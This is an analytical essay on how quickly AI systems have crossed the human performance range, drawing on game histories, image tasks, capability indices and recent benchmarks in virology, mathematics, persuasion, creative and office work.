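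A similar calculation shows how much the answer depends on whether influences add or multiply. In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, the pseudonymous writer tickybob (2025) supposed that people differ in intelligence only because they have different numbers of neurons. To produce all the variation we see, the SD of neuron count would have to be 76% of the average. The best of ten billion people, 6.5 SDs above the median, would then have 1 + 6.5 × 0.76 = 5.9 times as many neurons as the median person. Training a language model with six times as many parameters takes about 36 times the compute, so the range from the median person to a world-historical genius would span 1.5 OOMs.

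However, under the same bell curve, about 9% of people would have a negative number of neurons. If the differences multiply instead of adding, the genius has nearly 100 times as many neurons as the median person, and the range spans about four OOMs. The additive version implies about four SDs per OOM, and the multiplicative version implies 1.6.

### Problems with human SDs as a unit

An SD measures how rare a level of ability is among people, and equally rare steps may not be equally hard for a machine. IQ scores follow a bell curve largely because test publishers scale them that way, as a commenter pointed out to tickybob. If human differences come mostly from harmful mutations, as Grace suggested, an SD may correspond to repairing a few mutations, which AI developers don't have to do.

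Codeforces ratings offer a rough check because they work like Elo ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o was rated 808, o1-preview 1,258, o1 1,673 and o3 2,724. Dividing each increase by the gain in SDs gives about 290 rating points per SD for the first step, 450 for the second and 640 for the third. An AI whose rating rose steadily would therefore gain SDs more and more slowly as it approached the best competitors. This fits Greenblatt's suspicion that SDs overstate the pace near the top.

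A jagged profile makes it unclear where an AI stands in the human range. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* places GPT-4 with images at the 99th percentile on GRE Verbal, somewhere between the 8th and 22nd on AP English Literature, and below the 5th on Codeforces. Averaging these percentiles would be misleading for a job that needs all three skills. An AI's position also depends on the time and money available. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure AI ability, notes that AI agents usually do better than people when either is short and worse when there is plenty. The same agent might therefore beat the best professional when both have an hour but lose to the median one when both have a month.

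Uneven abilities don't always make the crossing longer. The best person in a profession may be only moderately good at each part of the work. If performance depends equally on eight unrelated abilities, like the ones on Shockley's list, someone 3.1 SDs above the median overall needs to be only about 1.1 SDs above it in each (3.1 divided by the square root of eight). An AI that started at the median in all eight and gained one SD a year in each would match the best person after about 1.1 years. But if it made no progress in one essential ability, it might never match them.

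Records of output also mix skill with luck. If luck accounts for half the variance in the logarithm of output in the profession where σ is 1, the σ for skill alone is 0.71. With average luck, the most skilled of 1,000 people would then produce about nine times as much as the median, instead of 22 times. At fourfold growth a year, the crossing takes 1.6 years instead of 2.2. If AI gains a fixed amount of output each year, the crossing takes 8 years instead of 21.

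On the same assumptions, the top performer among 1,000 people will typically be only 2.2 SDs above the median in skill, with the rest of their lead due to luck. An AI that starts at the median and gains one SD of skill a year would match that person's skill in 2.2 years, but would take 3.1 years to match the most skilled person in the group.

### Length and payoff

Even where a heavy tail doesn't lengthen the crossing, it raises the value of completing it. The AI that gains one SD a year needs 3.1 years to cross in either profession, but by the end its output has grown 22-fold in the heavier-tailed one and 2.5-fold in the other.

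In the heavy-tailed profession, most of this gain also comes late. The AI produces 2.7 times as much as the median member after one year, 7.4 times after two and 20 times after three. The third year adds twice as much output as the first two together, so an employer who judged the AI's prospects by its first year could badly underestimate them. Some takeoff forecasts similarly assume that each SD of research taste (skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments) multiplies its value by a fixed factor.

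An AI company can also increase its output by running more copies. In Greenblatt's scheme, each OOM gives three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, or 3.75 times as much labour. The additional 1.2 SDs of quality multiply output by another 3.3 if σ is 1, but by only 1.4 if σ is 0.3. Most of the benefit in the profession where σ is 0.3 therefore comes from having more workers. Extra copies help less with problems that are too hard for the median worker.

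METR points out that the value of a higher score can also rise steeply near the top of a test. Going from 95% to 100% reliability may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because someone has to check the work of a machine that fails one time in 20. METR suggests measuring such progress by how many times the error rate falls by a factor of ten. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.9% is as large an improvement as going from 90% to 99%.

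Elsewhere, extra ability may soon stop helping. Greenblatt thinks it still helps a lot at the top of AI research, because the best researchers at an AI company seem to use computing power much better than the median ones. He is unsure how far this continues, since an AI six SDs above the best human would be outside the range of variation his estimate is based on, and in some fields it might accomplish little more than the best human.

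## How long did machines take to cross the human range in games and image tasks?

Machines have already passed the best human players at chess and Go, so we can look up how long they took to cross the human range in these games instead of estimating it. AI Impacts has published case studies of several such tasks, including four games and two kinds of image recognition.

| Task | Start | End | Years | Main weakness of the evidence |
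|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 | Nobody has traced the source of the earliest ratings |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 | The start date comes from informed guesses |
| English draughts | Better than a novice, about 1956 | Roughly level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 | Mostly from Wikipedia, with some contradictions |
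| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 | The start date comes from private conversations |
| ImageNet (sorting photographs) | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | Better of two trained people, 2015 | 3 | Very few people took the test |
| Diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) | Just below the average specialist, 1996 | About equal to eight specialists, 2016 | 20 | Researchers tested the systems on different images |

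None of these intervals runs from the median member of a group to its best member. The intervals for games start at beginner level, far below the median player, and two of them end before clearly superhuman play. In draughts, the program Chinook never beat the champion Marion Tinsley. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* reports that the two drew six games in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer.

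The StarCraft figure is even less reliable. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts with programs for the original game and ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the sequel, StarCraft II. In December 2018 AlphaStar won 5–0 against MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Many observers attributed the win to superhuman speed and precision at the controls, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) mostly agrees. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds. *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players* (Gamepressure) reports that it outperformed 99.8% of players with that limit, which would still leave 200 people ahead of it in a community of 100,000.

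### Chess from beginner to champion

Chess is the best-documented case, because programs have had ratings on the human scale since the 1960s. In the next table, the first and last ratings come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and the 1967 rating comes from the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. The 1974 to 1983 ratings come from David Levy's *The intelligent gamer* (1984), and the 1988 rating comes from Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

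| Year | Program | Rating | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 | Beginner |
| 1967 | MacHack VI | 1,400 | Good high-school player |
| 1974 | Chess 4.0 and Kaissa | Just above 1,600 | Slightly above the average player (1,500) |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | About 1,850 | Strong club player |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,203 | Master |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,552 | Grandmaster |
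| 1997 | Deep Blue | Uncertain | Beat the world champion in a match |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | Above the highest human rating |

Programs probably passed the average player around 1970, so they took about 13 years to get from beginner to average. They took another 13 to reach master level and five more to reach grandmaster level. Going from grandmaster to champion took nine years if the end point is Deep Blue's match, or 18 if it is Rybka's rating. The crossing from average player to champion therefore took 27 to 36 years, compared with up to 49 years from beginner to champion.

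The two end dates differ so much partly because they refer to different kinds of machine. Deep Blue was a purpose-built computer, while Rybka's rating comes from a Swedish association that tests programs on ordinary hardware. Deep Blue's win was also narrow, at 3½ to 2½. Regan, who rates players by the quality of their moves, puts Deep Blue's play in that match at 2,850 and Kasparov's at 2,585, but the margins of error (190 and 260 points) are wide enough that the ranges overlap. For several years afterwards, the best programs and the best humans were closely matched. Deep Fritz drew a match with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and two programs drew with Kasparov in 2003. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½ to ½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik.

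In December 1988 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Thought's builders, reported in AIList Digest (1988) that the chess program had performed at about 2,660 over 25 games on the American rating scale, where Kasparov would have had 2,830 to 2,860. Grace (2013) reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that chess programs gained around 50 points a year over four decades. At that pace Deep Thought's successors would have caught Kasparov in about four years, but they took nine.

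Experts who knew the machines well disagreed about how much deeper search would improve them. Regan recounts that Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded in 1990 that searching more moves ahead, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's team projected that deeper search would bring a rating of 3,400. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

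AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump in the Swedish computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years' progress, and new hardware explains part of it.

### Practice and talent

A Go beginner plays badly mainly for lack of practice, so a range that starts with beginners measures training as well as talent. To see how much talent alone matters, imagine that everyone trained at Go for years. A rough guess is that the median person would reach a few dan, the grades for advanced amateurs, and that about ten stones would separate an unusually weak player from the best. (A stone is the unit of handicap. A player who is three stones weaker gets roughly three extra moves at the start to make the game even.)

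For neural networks near the size of the one in AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, doubling the network's size seems to add about one stone of strength. The trained range of ten stones would then correspond to ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold change in model size. If the median trained person reached 3 dan and the best professionals are equivalent to 9 dan, the gap between them is six stones, or a 64-fold change.

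Grace (2013) found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. At that pace, programs would take six years to gain six stones and ten years to gain ten, compared with more than 30 years to cross the range that begins with novices.

These numbers are guesses, and they fit poorly with Davidson's estimate that the range from intermediate amateur to champion spans one to three OOMs of training compute. Training a network a thousand times as large on the same number of games takes at least three OOMs more compute, even though ten stones is a smaller skill gap than the one Davidson considered.

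Chess ratings offer a check based on measured skill rather than imagined potential. SparkChess' *Chess Players in 2019* suggests that the 10,000th-best player has a rating between 2,200 and 2,400. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* counts 297,286 active rated players and ranks Magnus Carlsen first, with a rating of 2,841. The 10,000th player is in the top 4% of a group that already takes the game seriously, yet is 440 to 640 points behind Carlsen. For a gap in the middle of that range, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen would win about 22 games for each one he lost.

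Programs reached the level of the 10,000th player sometime between 1983, when Belle became a master, and 1988, when, according to Regan, Berliner's machine HiTech passed a rating of 2,400. They then took 9 to 14 years to beat the champion in a match, or 18 to 23 to exceed the human rating record. The crossing in chess is therefore shorter if beginners are left out, but it still takes a decade or two.

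### Photographs and eye scans

ImageNet is the main example of a fast crossing. In this test, a program gets five guesses at which of a thousand categories a photograph belongs to. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people took the test and got between 11% and 26% of the photographs wrong, with a median of 19%. The better of two people who had studied the categories got 5.1% wrong. The neural network AlexNet got 15.3% wrong in 2012, and a much deeper network got 4.5% wrong in 2015.

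AlexNet passed the untrained human median in a single step. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that every team in 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least a quarter of the images, as did every team in 2012 except AlexNet's.

When machines crossed the human range depends on whose performance the 5.1% error rate represents. AI Impacts treats it as trained human performance. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats it as average, and says that machines became superhuman in 2017, when they halved it. We don't know how well the best human could do, because nobody classifies ImageNet photographs for a living. Many human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. A few months of study would presumably remove many of these errors. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so the difference between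 5.1% and 4.5% means little.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs. In the case study *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson writes that machines took around ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates in the study are 20 years apart. The study measures performance by sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that a system catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it clears).

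| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 specialists | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88% | 84% |
| Another system, 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Another system, 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Google's system, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The 1996 program already caught more disease than the average specialist, but it raised a false alarm for about three times as many healthy patients. The systems of 2007 and 2013 raised even more false alarms. The technology may not have got worse, since researchers used different sets of images, but that difference makes the pace of progress hard to judge. The interval also covers only a small part of the human range, because it starts close to the level of a specialist.

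Good results on selected photographs didn't immediately carry over to clinics. A review in Retinal Physician describes a trial in Thailand in which a system matched retina specialists at diagnosis, but between 8% and 39% of the images failed its quality checks. Poor lighting and bad internet connections also caused problems. If we date the crossing by useful work in a clinic, it therefore ended later than 2016.

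### Hardware, money and new methods

How long a crossing takes depends on the resources people put into it. Grace estimates that faster hardware accounted for about half of the progress in both chess and Go, with large uncertainty. More recently, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributed 30 to 50% of the improvement in chess programs to computing power. It found that the 2013 version of the program Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version. Over the same period, a good home computer became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish.

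In Go, effort increased more abruptly. Most of the programs Grace surveyed in 2013 came from individuals, pairs or university groups. By early 2016, large companies were investing heavily, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for its match in October 2015.

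Methods changed too. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs, because Go has too many possible moves to search the way chess programs did. In 2006 programmers adopted a new kind of tree search that could use extra processors. In late 2014 they began to consider deep neural networks, which proved very effective.

Go programs played at amateur level for over 25 years, then crossed the whole professional range in at most four. In 2013 the best programs on a popular Go server were no stronger than 6 dan amateurs, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Silver and colleagues rated the AlphaGo of October 2015 at 3,144 and the version that beat Ke Jie at 4,858. That gain of about 1,700 points in 19 months is larger than the gap between an advanced amateur and the best human.

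A three-game match is weak evidence that AlphaGo was better than Ke Jie, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that played him. The newer version would have been the favourite against Ke Jie even if the older one could beat him in only 12% of games.

It is less clear how much time neural networks saved. If 9 dan professionals are as strong as 9 dan amateurs, as computer-go.info assumes, the best programs of 2013 were at least three stones weaker than those professionals. If they had kept gaining one stone a year, they would have caught up in 2016 at the earliest, about when AlphaGo did. But nobody knows whether the older methods could have kept up that pace, because each doubling of computing power was bringing a smaller gain. AlphaGo's budget and hardware also make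 it impossible to credit the whole gain to neural networks.

### Games as a base rate

*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) uses these histories as evidence that general AI will also take some time to cross the human range. A general system combines many skills. If each crosses the human range gradually and at a different time, overall performance shouldn't rise much faster than the individual skills do. Grace adds that backgammon took about two decades and that the clearest fast crossings were in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

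Other games support this, though the dates again depend on the standard. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years for limit hold 'em, a form of poker, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. But a program first developed in 2007 had already beaten a team of professionals. By that standard, the crossing would have taken little more than a decade.

The choice of tasks could make the crossing look slower or faster than is typical. Researchers are more likely to write the history of a task that occupied them for decades than of one that machines mastered in a month. But Grace warns that progress on easily measured tasks probably overstates progress on the things we care about. The games are also too similar to count as independent cases, since most involve searching through possible moves.

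With those reservations, machines have typically taken two to five decades to go from beginner level to the top human level in games. Going from the level of a strong trained player to that of the best took less time, from a few years in Go to one or two decades in chess. A crossing that took a few years would therefore have precedents, including ImageNet, but one that took a month, as Yudkowsky imagined, would not.

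One reason general systems may be faster is that their inputs are growing more quickly. If the 32-fold gain from better software and the eightfold gain from hardware multiply, effective compute for chess grew 256-fold in eight years, or 0.3 OOMs a year. Greenblatt estimates 1.2 OOMs a year for AI today. If the pace in chess had also been 0.3 from 1970 to 1997, the range from the average player to the champion would span about eight OOMs, which would take seven years at today's rate instead of 27. The analogy is rough because the chess figures refer to computing power during play, while Greenblatt's refers to training.

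General systems might also gain more from each increase in computing power. Grace notes that a chess program gains 30 to 60 points when its hardware doubles, while a very rough calculation from brain size and intelligence suggests 300 points for a doubling of the human brain. Going from average player to champion, a gain of 1,350 points, would take 23 to 45 doublings at the chess program's rate and four or five at the brain's. The brain calculation has the same weakness as Greenblatt's extrapolation from brain size.

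Differences in research effort could make today's AI systems cross the human range more slowly than Go programs did. AlphaGo benefited from a sudden rise in spending on a problem that mostly small teams had worked on before. AI companies already spend so much that they may not be able to repeat such an increase as their systems approach human level. But an AI that does research as well as a typical AI researcher can help build its successor, which a master-level chess program could not do.

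## How fast have language models moved through the human range?

A chess program has a single rating that can be compared with a person's. A language model can take a chemistry exam, write software and ask for a donation, and its place in the human range may differ for each task. Some researchers have tried to combine many such results on one scale, on which models seem to take about five years to go from the level of the average person to that of the best. Others have tracked individual skills and found that models crossed the human range much faster on some and haven't finished crossing it on others.

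### Human groups on Epoch AI's scale

The method behind Epoch AI's capability index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how steeply scores rise with capability:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e* to the power −*a*(*C* − *D*))

Epoch AI used 1,324 scores to estimate the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

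The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to this scale by treating each human group as if it were another model. If a group has taken a benchmark, its capability follows from turning the formula around:

*C* = *D* + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ *a*

On a benchmark with an invented difficulty of 2 and slope of 1.5, a group that scored 81% would have a capability of 3.0, and one that scored 22% would have 1.2. Where a group has taken several benchmarks, the estimate combines them. In early 2026 the lab published these results:

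| Group | Capability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Almost reached by early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

On these figures, models take about five years to go from average human to top performer, and two to three years to go from domain expert to top performer. The lab's 95% interval for the last date, May 2027 to March 2028, is too narrow, because a reasonable change in the assumed pace can move the date by a year. The forecast extends a straight line through the best models. To get from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 to 4.53 by October 2027, models would have to gain 0.8 units a year. Epoch AI's own line does not reach 4.4 until October 2028, though the lab refitted the scale, so its units may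 differ slightly from Epoch AI's.

The human data are even weaker. The four individual tiers depend on 12 scores. Both scores in the top-performer tier are 90%, one from the mathematics medallist and one from a leading player of a game in which people guess where a photograph was taken. Scores this close to the maximum are a poor measure of capability, because a small difference in score produces a large difference in estimated capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 units, more than a year of progress at Epoch AI's estimated pace, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.2. Very low scores cause a similar problem. On GPQA Diamond, the skilled generalists did slightly worse than guessing, so the formula ranks them below someone who answers at random.

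The lab also had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, because including them made the average human come out as more capable than the domain expert. The formula infers a benchmark's difficulty mainly from how AI models do on it. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were long hard for AI, so their scores on these tests inflated their estimated capability.

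One reader objected that AI clearly hadn't passed average humans, generalists or experts, since all three groups still had jobs. The lab replied that it was only comparing accuracy on closed technical questions, and that experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models.

### Different answers for different skills

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four. Each test-taker now has four abilities, and each benchmark gives a different weight to each of them. The lab also allowed for guessing. It named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most, and it made no forecast for one of them, older question-answering tests, because nobody has run current models on those. The other three give quite different pictures:

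| Ability | The best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Above every human group | |
| Long tasks with many steps | About level with skilled generalists | Above a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Above average humans, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |

Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on scientific knowledge. The date at which AI reaches "expert level" could therefore be 2023 if we measure scientific knowledge, 2025 if we use the old single scale, or 2027 if we measure performance on abstract puzzles.

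These estimates rest on very little data, since only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Many combinations of abilities fit those scores equally well, so the lab had to assume, for instance, that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, models are about to pass every human group on long tasks but are still below the average human on puzzles.

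Models have passed the top performers in scientific knowledge, but no leading scientist took the tests. The only top performers in the revised data are the best person on a set of reasoning problems and the photograph-guessing player (the lab now counts the mathematics medallist as a domain expert). The tests also reward breadth. On a hazardous chemistry test, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but working chemists don't need to remember all of chemistry.

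### Virology

A test gives a cleaner measure of how fast models cross the human range when many experts take it and each model's score comes with a percentile among them. The Virology Capabilities Test does this for a narrow skill, solving practical problems with laboratory protocols. Human experts with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities.

| Model | Release | Score | Percentile among experts | SDs from the median expert |
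|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61st | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69th | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th | 0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.6 |

The pace of 0.9 SDs a year mentioned earlier comes from these percentiles, but that calculation dates GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, five months before OpenAI released it. With the right date, a line through the six models rises by 1.1 SDs a year. At that pace, models would take a little under three years to go from the level of the median virologist to that of the best of 1,000.

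On a test of knowledge and judgement about laboratory work, models passed the median expert within about three months of GPT-4 Turbo's release and the 94th percentile 14 months later. The test does not cover the manual skill needed to carry out the work.

### Mathematics and programming

AI has already progressed faster in mathematics than the lab forecast. In July 2025, two language-model systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

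In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

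Fourteen months passed between the Olympiad and the Navier–Stokes proof. This isn't quite a crossing time, because an Olympiad medallist isn't a median mathematician. But in that time AI went from the level of the best school students to solving a problem no mathematician had solved. It did so 13 months before the lab expected it to match a top performer. The forecast was too late for mathematics, even if it turns out to be about right for other fields.

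The comparison with a single mathematician is not entirely fair, since about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The result therefore reflects the amount of labour as well as its quality. But labour alone would not have been enough, because mathematicians had already worked on the problem a great deal.

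Language models moved through the human range similarly quickly in programming contests. On Codeforces, OpenAI's models went from the 62nd percentile (o1-preview) to the 99.8th (o3) in well under a year.

Models are harder to place in the human range for professional programming. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition that grades a model's changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. To place that score, we would have to know how often maintainers would accept a typical programmer's work and a top programmer's work on the same tasks. The lab's scale for long tasks doesn't settle this either, because although it relies partly on a software engineering benchmark, none of the human scores in the data come from programming tests.

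### Persuasion

Nobody has compared AI with top salespeople in the same way, but persuasion is a large part of selling. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several groups of people argue for political positions in online chats. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group had a neutral chat about something else. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinion than the neutral chat did.

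| Persuaders | Number of people | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two experiments | | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

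The human range in persuasion is fairly narrow. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about twice that of a random member of the public. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that a new member of any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI, which places it at least 3.1 SDs above each group's average.

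Much of the AI's lead over the best people came from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. With these limits it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them.

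In another experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

Language models seem to have moved through the human range in persuasion in about three years at most. A 2023 review by Huang and Wang found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and the first of these experiments began in October 2025. The dates are only roughly comparable, because the earlier studies used different tasks.

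It is uncertain how far this extends to sales. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople might do better than the people they tested. Those people were strangers who could only type, whereas a seller of industrial machines may visit the same customer for years. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers questioned again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. People who had talked with the AI were no longer noticeably more generous after four and a half months.

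### Creative work

In creative work, AI had passed the average person by 2024 but has not clearly matched the best. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2024) compared models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for words as unrelated in meaning as possible. The best models beat the average person, but highly creative people were still well ahead. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande et al., 2026) tested people and newer models on the same five creative tasks. The best person still scored higher than the best model, although the leading models were getting close. On this evidence, going from the level of the average person to that of the best has already taken models more than two years.

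A drawing test places models more exactly within the human range. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) gave 14 models a fragment of a shape and asked them to turn it into the most original drawing they could. Raters judged the results alongside 300 human drawings, without knowing which came from machines. The average AI drawing was at the 83rd percentile of the human drawings for creativity, and GPT-6 Astra made the most creative AI drawings. However, the raters found it harder to recognise what the AI drawings showed.

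A model that averages at the 83rd percentile may still produce less than its share of outstanding work. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* reports that, on the word test, machines were no more creative than people on average, and people did better at the top of the distribution.

This would happen if a model's ideas vary less than people's do. Suppose that the creativity of human ideas follows a bell curve, and that an AI's ideas are at the 83rd percentile on average but vary only half as much. About one human idea in 740 would be at least three standard deviations above the human average, compared with one AI idea in 46,000. A company that needs a decent slogan should then use the AI, but a publisher looking for the best novel of the decade should read human submissions.

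There is some evidence that models do vary less. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite research in which the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' answers to the word test. They also asked 68 models from 2023 to 2026 for unusual uses of everyday objects. Over that period, the average difference in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where zero means no difference. Individual models may thus be improving while their ideas become more alike.

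The similarity of models' designs to one another also explains the large human lead in *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), which tests the design of web pages and other interfaces. The best models met the brief's requirements about 99% of the time, slightly more often than the human designers. But the overall score also counts how much a model's designs differ from those of other models, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 65.5, against 92.3 for the human designs. A customer who sees only one of the models' designs may not notice the similarity.

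### Ordinary office work

Most of these tests concern skills that few people use all day. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, April 2026, revised July 2026) covers more typical work. People rated AI answers to text tasks from jobs they had experience in, covering 6,648 kinds of task in total. A 7 out of 9 meant a manager could just about use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

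Across 41 models, 60% of the answers were usable without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. If we assume that an average worker would meet the average standard about half the time, these models were near the median of the human range. The share of usable answers varied fairly little by occupation. It was 63% for sales tasks, 56% for computing and mathematics, and 50% for law.

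The study's ratings can show when models start to cross the human range, but not when they finish. The top rating only means "better than average", so the best salesperson in the country and one who is slightly above average would both get a 9. The projection that 78 to 91% of answers will earn this rating by 2030 therefore doesn't imply that AI will match the best workers by then. Mertens and colleagues also assume that progress continues at its recent pace, and they treat their projections as an upper bound.

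Progress on these tasks was broad and fairly gradual. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from 60% to 70% between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. Success fell by only about seven percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. METR found a much steeper decline on its research and software tasks, where a model that almost always finishes short tasks may almost never finish long ones.

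Because length makes so little difference to success on office tasks, a small improvement lets a model do as well on tasks twice as long. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the length of task that models could handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original data. Yet success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

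The tasks were also easier than a real job in some ways. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, answers could be at most 700 words, and nobody had to open files or consult a colleague. The newest models in the study date from 2025, but even models from November 2026 fell short in Hong's test on real staff tasks.

### Yudkowsky's reassessment

By August 2025, models had been within the human range long enough for people to ask whether Yudkowsky's 2008 chart had held up. A Twitter user called its "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the time involved was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. Some readers pointed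 out that the chart was mainly about the room for intelligence above Einstein's. Yudkowsky confirmed that his concession was about how long AI would take to get from apparent idiot to apparent Einstein.

In the discussion that followed, several people tried to explain the slow crossing of the human range while still holding that human brains are nearly alike.

The first explanation is that language models learn by imitating text that people wrote. Millions of pages by ordinary writers are easy to collect, so a model reaches a roughly human level quickly. There is no comparable supply of text by people as capable as Einstein, and progress beyond that level requires new research. A critic replied that the length of tasks models can complete had risen smoothly, without slowing after GPT-4. The two sides were partly talking about different periods. Within a single training run, a model rises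 quickly from nothing to human level, but progress from one year's model to the next has been steady.

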